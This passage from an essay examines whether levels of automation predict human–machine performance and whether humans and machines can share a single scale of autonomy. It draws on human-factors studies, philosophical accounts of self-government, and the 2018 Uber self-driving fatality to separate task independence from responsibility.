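Researchers have also tested whether levels of automation predict how well people work with machines. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, re-examined a review of 18 such studies, only four of which included participants other than students. They added their own experiment to these four, in which licensed operators ran a simulated nuclear power station. The five studies gave 15 rank correlations between the level of automation and people's performance, workload or awareness of the situation,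 and 12 of them were zero.

This is weaker evidence against levels than it sounds, because the method gave two results the same rank unless they differed by a statistically significant amount. A small study could therefore miss a real effect and contribute a zero. Still, there is little evidence that levels predict how professionals will cope.

According to a US aviation report that Jamieson and Skraaning quote, several airlines first gave their pilots a strict ranking of automation levels and later dropped it. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, and these combinations, like the unranked pairs, have no natural order.

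### What defenders of levels can answer

The engineer David Kaber defended levels in the paper that Jamieson and Skraaning were answering. He argued that levels are handy, that designers have nothing better, and that the car industry has adopted them. Jamieson and Skraaning reject the second argument, because a tool that predicts badly doesn't become useful just because there is no alternative. Kaber has since given levels a smaller role. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) recommends them mainly for the first stage of design, when engineers are deciding which jobs a person or a machine could feasibly do, and recommends other methods for most later stages.

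Giving each function its own level is a fairly simple answer to the objection that a machine is at several levels at once. Endsley does this in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, much as Parasuraman and colleagues did, and allows each level to change over time. The taxi could then have full autonomy in steering and none in choosing the destination. The drawback is that a machine with ten functions has ten levels, so the scale gives a profile instead of a single rank.

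Ease of communication is a better argument for levels, although people often exaggerate it. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* reports that consumers are often confused about what automated cars can do, and proposes only two categories, driving and riding. Level 3 on the car industry's scale would be hard to place in either, because the person may look away from the road but must be ready to take over. Even so, the proposal suggests that the problem is too many levels. Drivers may find two clearly different categories more useful than six levels that only an engineer can tell apart.

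Levels are also useful for setting rules, such as a hospital's requirement that a trainee at level 2 operate only with a supervisor in the room. Most of the Defense Science Board's criticism doesn't apply to this use, because the Board was concerned with levels as a guide to designing machines.

The NIST group and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel kept their scores separate, as a profile, to avoid combining them into a single total. Someone who has to choose between two actors still has to decide how much weight to give each score, but at least that decision is then made openly.

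Evaluators can also limit comparisons to missions that two actors share, as SQuAL does. The doctor probably drives to work, so the doctor and the taxi share a mission. On that trip the doctor needs no one's approval and can go wherever there is a road, so the doctor has at least as much granted autonomy as the taxi and a wider choice of routes. The doctor's score of 5 for independence in the table was for hospital work, and applying it to driving would give a badly wrong result. The missile shares no mission with the other three, so it can't be compared with them this way.

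### Whether human and machine autonomy are the same property

All these replies assume that a person and a machine can have different amounts of the same thing. The strongest reason to doubt this is that people can choose what to do with their lives, and other people hold them responsible for what they do.

In philosophy, autonomy usually means self-government. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, begins with an account that would let machines have some of it. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden proposed three aspects of control, each a matter of degree:

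- how far the individual's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour
- how far those mechanisms arise from within, without an outside designer imposing them
- how far the individual can reflect on them and change them

The missile would be close to zero on all three of Boden's dimensions. The taxis in a fleet run the same software, so two cars that have worked on different streets for a year will still drive much alike. A coding agent can examine and revise its plan, but it usually carries little from one job to the next beyond any notes it keeps. Two doctors from the same medical school may treat patients quite differently after a year on different wards. Boden's dimensions therefore rank the doctor highest and the missile lowest, the reverse of the NIST independence axis, although both are meant to measure autonomy.

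Wheeler thinks even this is not enough for full autonomy, which also requires an agent to be able to form a plan for its own life and revise it as it learns. The trainee chose medicine and can give it up. The taxi goes where passengers send it, and the coding agent may invent subgoals, but it does this to carry out somebody else's request. Wheeler leaves open what would make a plan the machine's own, and whether the machine would have to be conscious. He doesn't rule out a machine that meets the standard, and suggests that known statistical methods might make one step towards it possible, which is acquiring new values and desires in response to evidence. Under his argument, people and machines could share a scale of autonomy, but today's machines would score very low on it, and hours worked without supervision would count for almost nothing.

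Responsibility is harder to fit on any scale. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. About a second before the impact it determined that emergency braking was necessary, but the engineers had disabled automatic emergency braking to avoid erratic stops. Wheeler says the car can't be to blame, which leaves the company, the designers, the engineers and the safety driver. Bradshaw and colleagues say more generally that people hold only other people responsible for consequences, and that only people decide how much authority to give a machine.

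Responsibility does not increase with task autonomy, so it can't be the top level of the same scale. A trainee at supervision level 1 may only watch but is still answerable for lying to a patient, while the driverless taxi isn't answerable for any of the thousands of decisions it makes each day without approval.

In *The age of machine autonomy?*, Bächle argues that debating whether machines can be autonomous is unproductive because the two sides start from different premises. Those who tie autonomy to free will conclude that machines can't have it, but people may not have it either. He prefers to treat autonomy as a relation. A person's freedom depends on laws, language and a working body, and a machine's depends on networks, maps and the people who maintain it. This fits the earlier example of the doctor, who is more independent in a car than on a ward. But Bächle then calls the sociable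 humanoid robot "the most autonomous artificial agent there is right now", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that autonomy isn't a property of individual things.

The functional argument for a common scale doesn't depend on answering these questions. Air & Space Forces Magazine suggested "blue-suit evaluation" for autonomous systems, which means judging them as the Air Force judges its own people. Similarly, a hospital deciding whether a program or a trainee should read tonight's scans needs to know how many scans each one misreads, on which kinds of patient, and how often each one needs help. It can find this out without taking a view on free will. The Defense Science Board offers some support for a common scale when it remarks that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers. Commanders supervise both, and can reasonably ask how much supervision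 each needs for a given task.

Bradshaw and colleagues would resist going further, because they see people and machines as very different kinds of thing. In 2013 they expected even the best machines to remain limited in generality for the foreseeable future, and people to stay better at reasoning, learning and noticing what the context requires. Today's language models have weakened their argument about generality but not the one about responsibility, which doesn't depend on how capable the machines are.

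The functional case seems right about tasks. The same scale can measure how much help a program and a trainee each need to read a scan. Choosing one's own goals and being accountable for one's actions are separate properties, and a high score for independence is not evidence of either.

The difference matters in practice even when two scores are equal. A hospital can discipline a trainee at supervision level 3 who fails to call for help, but it can't discipline a scan-reading program at the same level that fails to do so. Before giving the program the same freedom, the hospital must also decide which person or company will answer for its mistakes.
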